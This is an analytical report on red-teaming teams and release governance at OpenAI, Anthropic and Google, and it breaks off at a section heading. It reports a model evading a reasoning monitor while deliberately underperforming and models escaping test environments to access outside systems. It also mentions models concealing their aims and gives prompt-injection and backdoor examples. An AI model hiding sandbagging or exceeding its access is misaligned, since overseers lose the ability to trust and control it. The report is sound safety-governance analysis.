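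The framework's development rules for Critical models apply regardless of release plans, and OpenAI followed them for a model that was only possibly Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

On August 18 OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding its largest planned run until it had more evidence of aligned behaviour, and many other jobs that did not yet meet the new security rules were also on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's new monitoring added roughly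 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never paused any development over safety before.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 with new safety and security requirements. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating, by then with much better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of those flaws from its training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

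The most persuasive evidence came from two attacks on real software, which OpenAI described in the system card. Experts supervised Astra but could not give it hints. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a web browser's protections and run commands on the computer. The experts then realized that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defenses, so they had Astra try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the other attack, Astra found a way within 12 hours to gain greater control of a hardened operating system.

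An outside security firm, Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the Critical rating, though it could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not "many" systems. That choice counts in its favor, although a reputation for finding flaws also helps sell a model to security teams.

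### The conditions for release

OpenAI confirmed the rating and announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, on September 3, so the confirmed rating caused little of the delay. Most of the delay came from the suspicion in early August.

OpenAI had to reduce two dangers to a level it considered acceptable. One was that people would use Astra to attack well-protected systems. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, and Astra turned down 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for cyberattack help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers at first, and then to vetted defenders. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92% with vetted access.

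The other danger was that Astra would attack something without being asked. In tests with decoy targets and no production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys more than half the time and Astra never did. OpenAI still added monitoring that can stop a task midway, and warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI's internal testers and four private red-teaming organizations tested the safeguards before release. The internal testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could use the model's private reasoning and the rules its filters followed. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build attacks, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. The private organizations found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI does not say whether any of these findings changed the release date.

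On November 5, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, and expanded access for trusted defenders.

### Who decided about Astra

OpenAI has not said publicly who ordered the August pauses. Its August posts use "we" throughout. For the release, OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" determined that the safeguards were sufficient. It has not said whether "leadership" meant the chief executive or a designate, or whether anyone in the advisory group disagreed.

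Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, took part in a press briefing on the pause, and Mia Glaese, whose division had absorbed the safety teams in July, briefed reporters on the Critical rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Both probably had a say in these decisions, but the briefings are weak evidence that either of them made the decisions.

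The board's role is even less clear. UNB, drawing on an Associated Press interview with Zico Kolter, says his four-member Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of any model it considers unsafe. The four posts OpenAI published about Astra between August 7 and September 3 do not mention the committee. It may have reviewed and approved the launch, or it may have had little to do with it.

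### Why one finding stopped work and the other did not

The obvious explanation is that OpenAI had a written threshold in one case and not in the other. It had decided years earlier that a model with these abilities would need special treatment, so in August 2026 its staff only had to show that Astra might have them. In April 2025 the testers had no such rule, and that same month OpenAI dropped persuasion, arguably the risk closest to flattery, from those it tracked under the framework. The testers therefore had to argue that their impression mattered more than the numbers.

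But the threshold cannot explain the whole slowdown. OpenAI wrote about the two-week training pause in the past tense on August 18, so it probably began by August 4, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. At a security conference that same week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. The July incident explains this part of the slowdown much better. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini, but on September 1 it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. The threshold better explains the extra restrictions on Astra from August 7 and the delay to its release.

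Severity matters too, though it is hard to separate from the threshold, because OpenAI writes thresholds only for dangers it already considers severe. A model that flatters users too much can do serious harm, though the danger is less obvious than that of a model that can break into well-protected systems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. An update that was live for a few days cannot have caused most of these cases, but they show that a chatbot that validates everything can harm someone who is unwell. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is a small share of a very large number of people, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no test that would have revealed the danger to them.

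The evidence also differed. Astra's testers could show a browser running commands it should have blocked, and a colleague who doubted them could repeat the attack. GPT-4o's testers had only a feeling about the model. They were right, but an executive deciding on a launch could easily treat their view as a matter of taste. A written rule helps only if testers can produce evidence to check against it, so the lack of a sycophancy test did as much damage as the lack of a rule.

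The case for government attention as a cause is weaker, though that attention had certainly grown. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its previous model to approved partners, the first time the government had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). That month President Trump also signed an order setting up reviews of new models, which Semafor called "nominally voluntary". Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that the scheme could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and that Altman called the review of Astra a "productive process". OpenAI therefore had good reason to find problems before officials did.

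A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which suggests the company decided first. Government attention may have affected how openly OpenAI described the problem or how long the release took, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the pause.

Even the threshold left OpenAI's leaders a lot of freedom. They still judged their own safeguards, although the rule made them do a good deal of work first, which is more than the GPT-4o testers achieved. The Astra case does not disprove the claim that Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

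Another finding about Astra was not tied to a threshold. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that these worked less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra ever tried this in secret, the company probably could not catch it reliably. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested how easy Astra was to monitor, but it had limited time and could not finish testing the model as an agent.

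OpenAI had reasons for releasing Astra anyway. It had seen the problem mostly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor in other tests. In its sabotage tests, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught nearly everything. These arguments are reasonable, but OpenAI needed nothing beyond them to release Astra despite the finding. The July incident and the government's interest were as relevant to this finding as to the cyber finding, but they did not stop the release. OpenAI says in the system card that it will not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it does not say what the limit is.

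## Anthropic: the Frontier Red Team and the teams that test each launch

The Frontier Red Team, Anthropic's best-known group of testers, looks for dangerous abilities in the company's Claude models. Since March 2026 it has been part of the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. The institute's stated goal is to tell the world what the company is learning about AI. Other teams attack Claude's safeguards, test its behaviour and try to break into the company's systems. Under Anthropic's published rules, none of these teams decides whether a model is released.

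### From one employee to a research team

Anthropic's early red-teaming was academic research. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), it paid online crowdworkers to get harmful answers from its models. It also brought in outsiders to look for more serious dangers. According to Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, checked whether the models could gather resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down. A contractor looked for misuse that might affect national security.

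Anthropic made national security a separate programme in 2023. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) came out five days after the White House commitments and described the company's biosecurity testing of Claude. Anthropic's later *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* names six teams that were doing safety and security research, including Alignment, Security, and Trust & Safety. The new programme was not part of any of them. It was led by one member of the technical staff, a former British government official who was starting a team. This was probably Logan Graham, who was leading the Frontier Red Team in July 2026.

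By early 2025 the team belonged to both the policy and the research organizations, according to Heaton (2025). *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* describes it as a technical research team. Heaton was well placed to know where the team sat, since he worked on it and was recruiting researchers and engineers for it in the United States and Britain, but his post does not make clear which organization set its priorities. A month later Anthropic published *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) under the heading "Policy", which suggests that the team sat mainly in the policy organization, though a blog heading is weak evidence of a reporting line. Neither post gives a headcount, nor does the announcement of the team's next move, so it is hard to tell how much the team has grown since 2023, when it had one employee.

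The March 2025 post describes the team's work on four model releases over a year. On Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, Claude went from solving about 5% of the challenges to about a third, within five attempts at each. With researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the team tested models on simulated networks of about 50 computers. The models could not attack these networks alone, but they succeeded with a set of tools that security researchers had built. In biology, Claude overtook leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Novices who used Claude wrote better plans for a weapons-related task than novices without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

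Anthropic concluded from these results that Claude was getting close to the threshold at which its policy required stronger safeguards. So it put more money and staff into preparing them, months before a launch depended on the finding. By February 2026 those safeguards covered its most powerful models.

### Into the Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into the new Institute, along with the Societal Impacts research team, which studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team, which tracks AI's effects on jobs. Clark took the title of Head of Public Benefit. The announcement does not name his manager, who is presumably the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

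Anthropic kept its Public Policy organization separate, under Sarah Heck. That team argues for the company's positions on matters such as export controls and energy prices. The separation should help the red team's credibility, since an official who reads that a model can break into networks may wonder whether the writer also wants something from the government. But the Institute still faces outward. None of the five usual placements fits it exactly, and policy comes nearest. (Google later moved one of its own testing teams to its policy arm.)

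The team does not appear to have moved again since. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, which includes work from October 2026, still presents it as a distinct research team. In October the company launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which its *Security* news page describes as a long-term commitment to securing the systems everyone depends on. The description does not mention the red team, though such a programme could easily draw on the team's staff.

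### Which team tests what

Anthropic's release policy assigns risk assessment to "internal subject matter experts" without specifying further. Outsiders have to infer the division of labour from what each team publishes and how the company describes it. It is fairly clear what each team tests, but less clear who signs off on a given result before a given launch.

| Team | What it tries to find out | Evidence of its testing |
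|---|---|---|
| Frontier Red Team | What Claude could do in cyberattacks, biology and autonomous work | Results from four releases (March 2025); cyber tests of Claude 4 (July 2025) |
| Safeguards | Whether people can get past the filters and other limits on misuse | Research on jailbreaks and automated red-teaming |
| Alignment | Whether Claude behaves honestly and safely when nobody is attacking it | Assessments before the release of significantly more capable models |
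| Security | Whether intruders or insiders could steal or alter a model | Plans for outside intrusion tests and an in-house team (October 2024) |

The Frontier Red Team's link with launches is clearest in cybersecurity. Its research blog includes the cyber tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the team ran with an outside firm, Pattern Labs. The blog also describes an experiment in which Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The team learned about AI systems that run businesses, but the results would not have been a reason to delay a model. Much of the team's output is similar research aimed at future models.

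Safeguards is closer to what other companies call trust and safety, but it does more research. *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team* describes research on risks after a model's release, including work on defenses against misuse and on finding weaknesses in those defenses. In the invented case of the virologist who splits a dangerous request into a dozen harmless ones, the Frontier Red Team would want to know how much the answers help, while Safeguards would want to know why the filter let them through.

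Anthropic's *Alignment* page says that the team's researchers develop methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and also test whether it is. These testers know the model well, but they are partly evaluating their own team's work. One remedy is to deliberately build models with hidden bad behaviour and see whether the tests catch it. Anthropic did this in 2026 but admitted in October that it had done so less extensively than it intended.

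Anthropic's requirements are looser for internal use than for public release. According to its *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, the official who oversees its release policy "can (and usually will)" let staff use a new model temporarily before the Alignment team finishes its audit. This early use matters because Anthropic's models now write much of its code. The company promises to examine such decisions in later reports.

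Two teams can also each handle part of the same problem. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* found that Claude had reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. That report appeared under the Frontier Red Team's name, while the Alignment team published a separate assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents. If the red team also ran the original tests, which its name on the report suggests but does not prove, it was investigating its own work. It deserves some credit for publishing the result.

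Testing can create its own risks. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that contractors had used Claude without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000. An internal setting had turned off both logging and blocking, so nobody reviewed the suspicious exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even a relatively unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

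A company that relies on red-teamers as a safeguard also has to manage the risks of their unusual access. None of the four teams in the table is clearly responsible for this. Vendor screening seems like a job for Security, and missing logs for Safeguards.

### An automated red team against the bounty hunters

By February 2026 Anthropic had a bug bounty programme that paid outsiders who could get past Claude's safeguards, with hundreds of participants. That month it publicly set a goal of developing an internal red-teaming method that would find at least as many serious weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants combined. It had only "moderate confidence" of meeting its deadline of January 1, 2027.

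It finished on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties the company had run on its biological weapons filters between April 20 and September 11. The comparison used the same 8 questions and 3 generations of filters, or 24 question-filter pairs. The system beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and matched it on the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

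This result is impressive but has some limitations. Anthropic chose the test, ran it and judged the outcome, and as of October 19 it had promised a detailed account but not yet published one. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covered only biological ones. Beating the best entry on each question is also not quite the same as matching everything that hundreds of people found, because a weaker entry may reveal a flaw that the winner missed. However, Anthropic judged its own findings "more substantial in aggregate", which answers this objection if the judgment is right.

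The test's speed may matter more than its score. A two-month bounty reveals little about a filter that engineers rebuilt last week. A two-day test can finish before a launch meeting and leave time to fix a problem and test again. In the invented case, the tester had six days left after the fix and a handful of successful attacks to argue about. With a system like Anthropic's, she would have had a far larger sample, and her opinion would have mattered less.

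Anthropic does not name the team that built the system, which is the company's largest known advance in red-teaming in 2026. It was probably Safeguards rather than the Frontier Red Team, because the system tests the strength of filters and the policy describes the goal as red-teaming of "deployment safeguards".

### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. Four parties have a part in it:

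- The chief executive, Dario Amodei.
- The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who carries out the policy, interprets it and approves releases. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024.
- The board of directors.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, who can elect a majority of the board.

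According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, in the first version of the policy Anthropic defined levels of ability and the protections each required, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. It named the levels "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. ASL-3 protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.

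By May 2025 this had become a detailed procedure. Staff ran a full set of tests when a model was notably more capable than the last one they had tested, or when six months' worth of better methods for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. The tests had to include versions of the model without safety training. Staff then wrote a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was safely below the threshold. If staff could not show that it was, the company had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

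In the next step, before releasing a model above the threshold, Anthropic had to show by red-teaming that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help from it consistently. Otherwise it had to restrict the model. The policy deliberately set no pass mark, number of hours or level of access. The virologist's 4 successes in 50 attempts might have passed, because that is arguably not consistent, or might just as easily have failed, because anyone patient enough to make 50 attempts gets 4 answers. The same two people also decided whether a model passed, and had to share that decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead.

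Anthropic did not fully follow its procedures in the first year. In October 2024, it reviewed its compliance and found that one round of tests had run three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, so they could have underestimated what Claude could do. The company thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with the one that took effect in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

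| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a review | A notably more capable model, or six months of better testing methods | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Board and Trust | Learn of the decision before the company goes ahead | Learn of it after approval, but must approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with other developers |
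| If safeguards fall short | The company restricts the model and further training | The company promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Red-teaming | Must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to succeed consistently | One of several protections that must stay at least as strong as before |

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that one company cannot make the world safe alone. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. It therefore split the policy into what it will do regardless of competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide part unilaterally.

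A rule that depends on clear test results is also hard to apply when the tests stop giving them. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming hard to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked.

Under the old rule, executives had to restrict a model if they concluded that a safeguard had failed its test. The important change for red-teamers is that this restriction is no longer automatic. Executives can now acknowledge a high risk, explain why the benefits outweigh it, and release the model. The new standard for filters is also relative. Filters have to be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used for this purpose, so a result of 4 in 50 would meet the standard if the original filter did no better.

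The revision did strengthen the board and the Trust in one situation. Anthropic might accept that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk, but argue that its model adds little because competitors' models are just as dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the risk report unless the board and the Trust both agree. Either body can therefore block a report that relies on the excuse most likely to tempt a company in a race. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose own power this rule limits, would probably decide whether the argument plays a major role, because the officer makes the "judgment calls" about what the policy means.

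In April 2026, the Trust also gained the power to ask for an outside review of a risk report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and anyone who suspects a breach can report it to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A red-teamer whose result was left out of the report therefore has a decent chance of noticing and a way to complain.

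As at OpenAI, the decision-makers must consider a serious finding but may still release the model. Anthropic is clearer about who is responsible, because it specifies two officers and does not let the chief executive pass the decision to an unnamed designee. But if Kaplan still holds the post, one of the two people who judge a model's risks also heads the company's science.

### What the prospectus adds

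Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on October 26, 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust would generally keep the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors after the listing. The seven founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to stockholders, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary investors would therefore have little power to make Anthropic release a model faster.

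The founders may also be able to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they can do so if they and the employees act together. He also thinks the Trust looks like a competent governance body but not much like an AI safety body. This matters for the veto over risk reports, because a trustee who is an expert in public policy or charity may find it hard to dispute a technical argument that Amodei and the company's chief scientist both support.

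The listing adds a new pressure. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes experts who think the structure leaves the company wide freedom to decide what counts as benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. One example would be a red team's finding shortly before a major launch.

The risk warnings bear more directly on testing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It also warns that its models perform a growing share of its safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that research. Companies write such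 sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to include everything that could go wrong. This one is still unusual because it warns, in effect, that the evidence behind future release decisions could get worse. An automated red team would have the same weakness if it relied on the models it was supposed to check.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, publicly because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organizations access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could find and fix flaws in important systems before attackers had similar help.

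The Responsible Scaling Policy does not seem to have required this. Of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None concerns hacking, and Anthropic's notes on the April and May versions do not mention a hacking threshold either. The 2025 policy listed cyber operations as an ability to keep under assessment, but set no threshold for them, and said that the company might consider tiered access or a phased release for models with advanced cyber skills. Anthropic did roughly that with Mythos Preview, under a later policy that had no hacking threshold.

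On April 2 the company had also amended the policy to make clear that it could pause development, or take similar steps, whenever it thought fit. It said it was responding to readers who had found the February text unclear, and it may not have had Mythos Preview in mind.

The decision formally belonged to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Trust would have had to approve a risk report that relied on comparisons with competitors, but a company holding a model back has little need for such comparisons. Both bodies may well have discussed the decision anyway, given its importance.

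The Frontier Red Team's role is clearer in the testing and the aftermath than in the decision. Cybersecurity is one of its main subjects, and the team had run the cyber tests on earlier models, so it very probably produced much of the evidence. *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reported in July that Graham, the team's leader, had spoken publicly about the dangers that prompted Glasswing. The team later drew on experience from the project to launch a service that scans open-source software for flaws. This is good evidence that cybersecurity drove the decision, but it does not establish that the team recommended a limited release or that a wider one would have needed its consent.

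The case complicates the lesson of OpenAI's Astra, because Anthropic restricted its model four months earlier without a written threshold for cyberattacks. Executives who take a danger seriously can evidently act on a finding without a rule. But the same executives could have widened access a week later without breaking any rule, and a red team that disagreed would have had no written threshold to cite. The restriction was also relatively easy to accept, since Anthropic could still let large organizations use the model and gain a good deal of attention for its caution. A finding that called for shelving a model altogether would be a harder test. Axios reported that by November many Anthropic employees doubted that the company's strongest internal models could be safely released.

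### Influence over launches, or a public voice?

The team's own description supports the second answer. Its mission is to speed up coordination on AI safety by producing evidence of new risks and trying out defenses, and it aims to explain technical results to decision-makers in government and industry. Recent work on its page includes proofs that open-source software is secure and the solution to an old puzzle about the origins of a cryptographic standard. None of this work tests whether Claude is fit for release. In July 2026 Graham was calling for industry-wide safety standards, which fits the head of a public-facing team better than someone whose main job is approving launches.

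The team's manager doesn't appear in the release procedure either. As a fellow founder, Clark can presumably speak to Amodei whenever he likes. That access may be more useful than a formal role while the two get on, but it won't help a future head of the Institute who lacks the same history.

The public work and the launches are still connected. The biology results of 2025 led Anthropic to prepare stronger safeguards. According to its announcement, what the Institute learns will inform how the whole company acts. When a team publishes its methods, executives also find it harder to ignore a bad result, because outsiders know what the team tests and will notice if the next report leaves out a subject. But this pressure applies only to findings the company lets the team publish, so it is weakest for those that are most embarrassing or most dangerous to describe.

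Anthropic made a different case for the team in 2025, when it wrote that the work "helps us move faster, not slower". It reasoned that a company with tests and thresholds ready in advance can release a model confidently, without stopping to work out whether it is safe. A critic could read this as an admission that the red team exists to make launches easier. A more charitable reading is that executives listen to the team early partly because they don't see it as an obstacle. Both readings fit a team that has much more influence when it reports problems early than when it reports them late.

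The team's audience outside the company has also become less dependable. In 2025 its most prominent work was with the US government, including a partnership in which the National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude in a classified setting for knowledge about nuclear weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in September an appeals court upheld the designation, Nolan reports. A red team on the policy side gets part of its standing inside the company from the officials who want its findings, and it can't control whether those officials keep working with the company.

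## Google: three red teams and a move out of DeepMind

Google's red-teamers work in three departments. Hackers in the security organization attack its AI products as a criminal or a foreign intelligence service would, and testers in Trust and Safety try to get the products to produce harmful content. A third group checks whether Google's Gemini models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This group belonged to Google DeepMind, which builds the models, until Google decided in August 2026 to move it to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy.

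No published document gives any of the three red teams the authority to stop a release. Google's safety framework requires someone to accept the remaining risk before a highly capable model is released, but the current version does not specify who.

### Hackers in the security organization

The AI Red Team grew out of the group of hackers who had long broken into Google's own systems to test its defenses. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, gave examples of the attacks it prepares for. In one, an email service uses a language model to spot scams. A scammer adds a paragraph telling the model that the message is legitimate, in white text on a white background so the recipient can't see it. In another, a student with access to an essay-grading model retrains it to give top marks to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". The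 team also looks for ways to extract private data that a model memorized in training.

According to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), testers in these simulated attacks may target only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. They may not bribe or threaten anyone or touch real customer data, and they must log everything they do. If an attack on a model requires access to an internal system, Google's traditional red team can help the AI specialists get that access.

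Fabian and Rosenblatt also point out that most security problems appear only once Google has built a model into a product that can read private documents or do things in the world, such as unlock a front door. Before then, these testers are mainly interested in whether they could steal the model. Their most useful findings will therefore tend to come late in development or after a launch.

Fabian was head of Google's red teams in 2023 and director of red teaming in 2026, and the 2026 article appeared in a series from Google Cloud's security office. This is good evidence that security owns the team, as it does at Microsoft, but it does not show who Fabian reports to. Google does not seem to have published how many exercises the team runs.

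### Content testers in Trust and Safety

Google's Content Adversarial Red Team (CART) completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to the company's *Progress Report* (2026). The exercises covered text, audio, images, video and AI agents, and their subjects included child safety. CART's testers work without a script to look for harms that standard tests miss, and Google adds automated attacks to search more widely.

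The number is hard to interpret because Google does not say how long an exercise lasts, how many exercises found something serious, or how many changed a launch. At seven a week, many were probably short tests of single features, which would make sense for a company that puts AI into so many products.

The report does not state which department CART belongs to, but Laurie Richardson, the vice president for Trust and Safety, wrote its foreword. Fabian and Rosenblatt also attribute Google's red-teaming for content abuse to Trust and Safety, so it is fairly certain that Trust and Safety owns CART.

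Google's Novel AI Testing team also does similar work, evaluating new kinds of product such as agents and a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's personal data. Google has also built an imitation of the web where it can attack agents without exposing the real internet to them. For the agent in Chrome, it uses an automated system in which language models produce variations on attacks written by security researchers. The company now calls this red-teaming too, although its security staff used the term more narrowly in 2023.

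### DeepMind's tests for severe risks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it is to each level. They give the model tools and extra computing power so that the results reflect what a determined user might get out of it.

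Google also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, to catch a model that could reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, internal experts, and outside ones if needed, examine it more closely and help shape a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Red-teaming is one way to test those safeguards.

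In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be "significant" but not "severe". One level covers weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google cannot rule out them undermining human control.

Google publishes this work model by model and gives no annual count. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the risks the framework then covered as weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and manipulation, with misalignment as an exploratory addition. The outside firms Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode also assessed Gemini 3, and the UK AI Security Institute had early access. Google concluded that the model was safe to deploy.

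The framework does not assign any of these tests to a team. According to press accounts of the 2026 move, the responsibility group ran the weapons tests. That group or DeepMind's researchers may have run the others.

### The warning about Bard

Global affairs had included AI reviewers before. The Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed new projects against Google's AI principles, moved into the division's compliance unit in 2022. Google said the change was meant to centralize governance across its products. Some team members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its customers, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED article from early 2024.

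In March 2023, the team reviewed Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, which the company was hurrying to release. The New York Times reported the following month that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release because the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. It also reported that the team's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Bloomberg then reported that Gennai had overruled a risk evaluation by team members who found that Bard was not ready. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

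Gennai disputed the meaning of these events more than the facts. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead. She also said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks to the analysis. She told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone. By her account, she sent the expanded analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

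Both sides agree that the reviewers objected, that Gennai changed their assessment and that Google launched, but they disagree about whether her changes weakened or strengthened the assessment. Outsiders would need both versions of the document to judge.

Even Gennai's version suggests that the leaders saw a list of risks without the reviewers' advice not to launch. That is a large omission, because every new product has risks, and an executive can read a list of them and approve the launch without feeling that they have overruled anyone. The evaluation reached the second of the four degrees at best, because the leaders considered the risks and went ahead. If the Times' sources were right, the leaders considered a softened version of the risks, and the evaluation had even less force.

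The reviewers had done what a red team does at the end of its work, though they were not red-teamers. Being outside the product organization did not help them much, because their own director changed their document. Calling Bard an experiment gave her grounds to treat their recommendation as out of order.

### The transfers of 2024

Google was soon restructuring the Responsible Innovation team, which had lost its leader, according to four people cited in OODA Loop's summary of the WIRED article. A spokesperson told WIRED that the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

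In April 2024 chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said Google had also recently moved "other responsibility teams" into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing. He did not name those teams, but the timing makes it likely that they included some of the Responsible Innovation staff.

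Pichai wanted safety staff to work at "crucial points in the development cycle", and he expected the new structure to make it clearer who was responsible for what. In the same memo, he promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more money for red-teaming. The new structure divided the work fairly cleanly between DeepMind's responsibility staff, who worked beside the people building the models, and Trust and Safety, which tested what Google made with those models.

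### The move to global affairs

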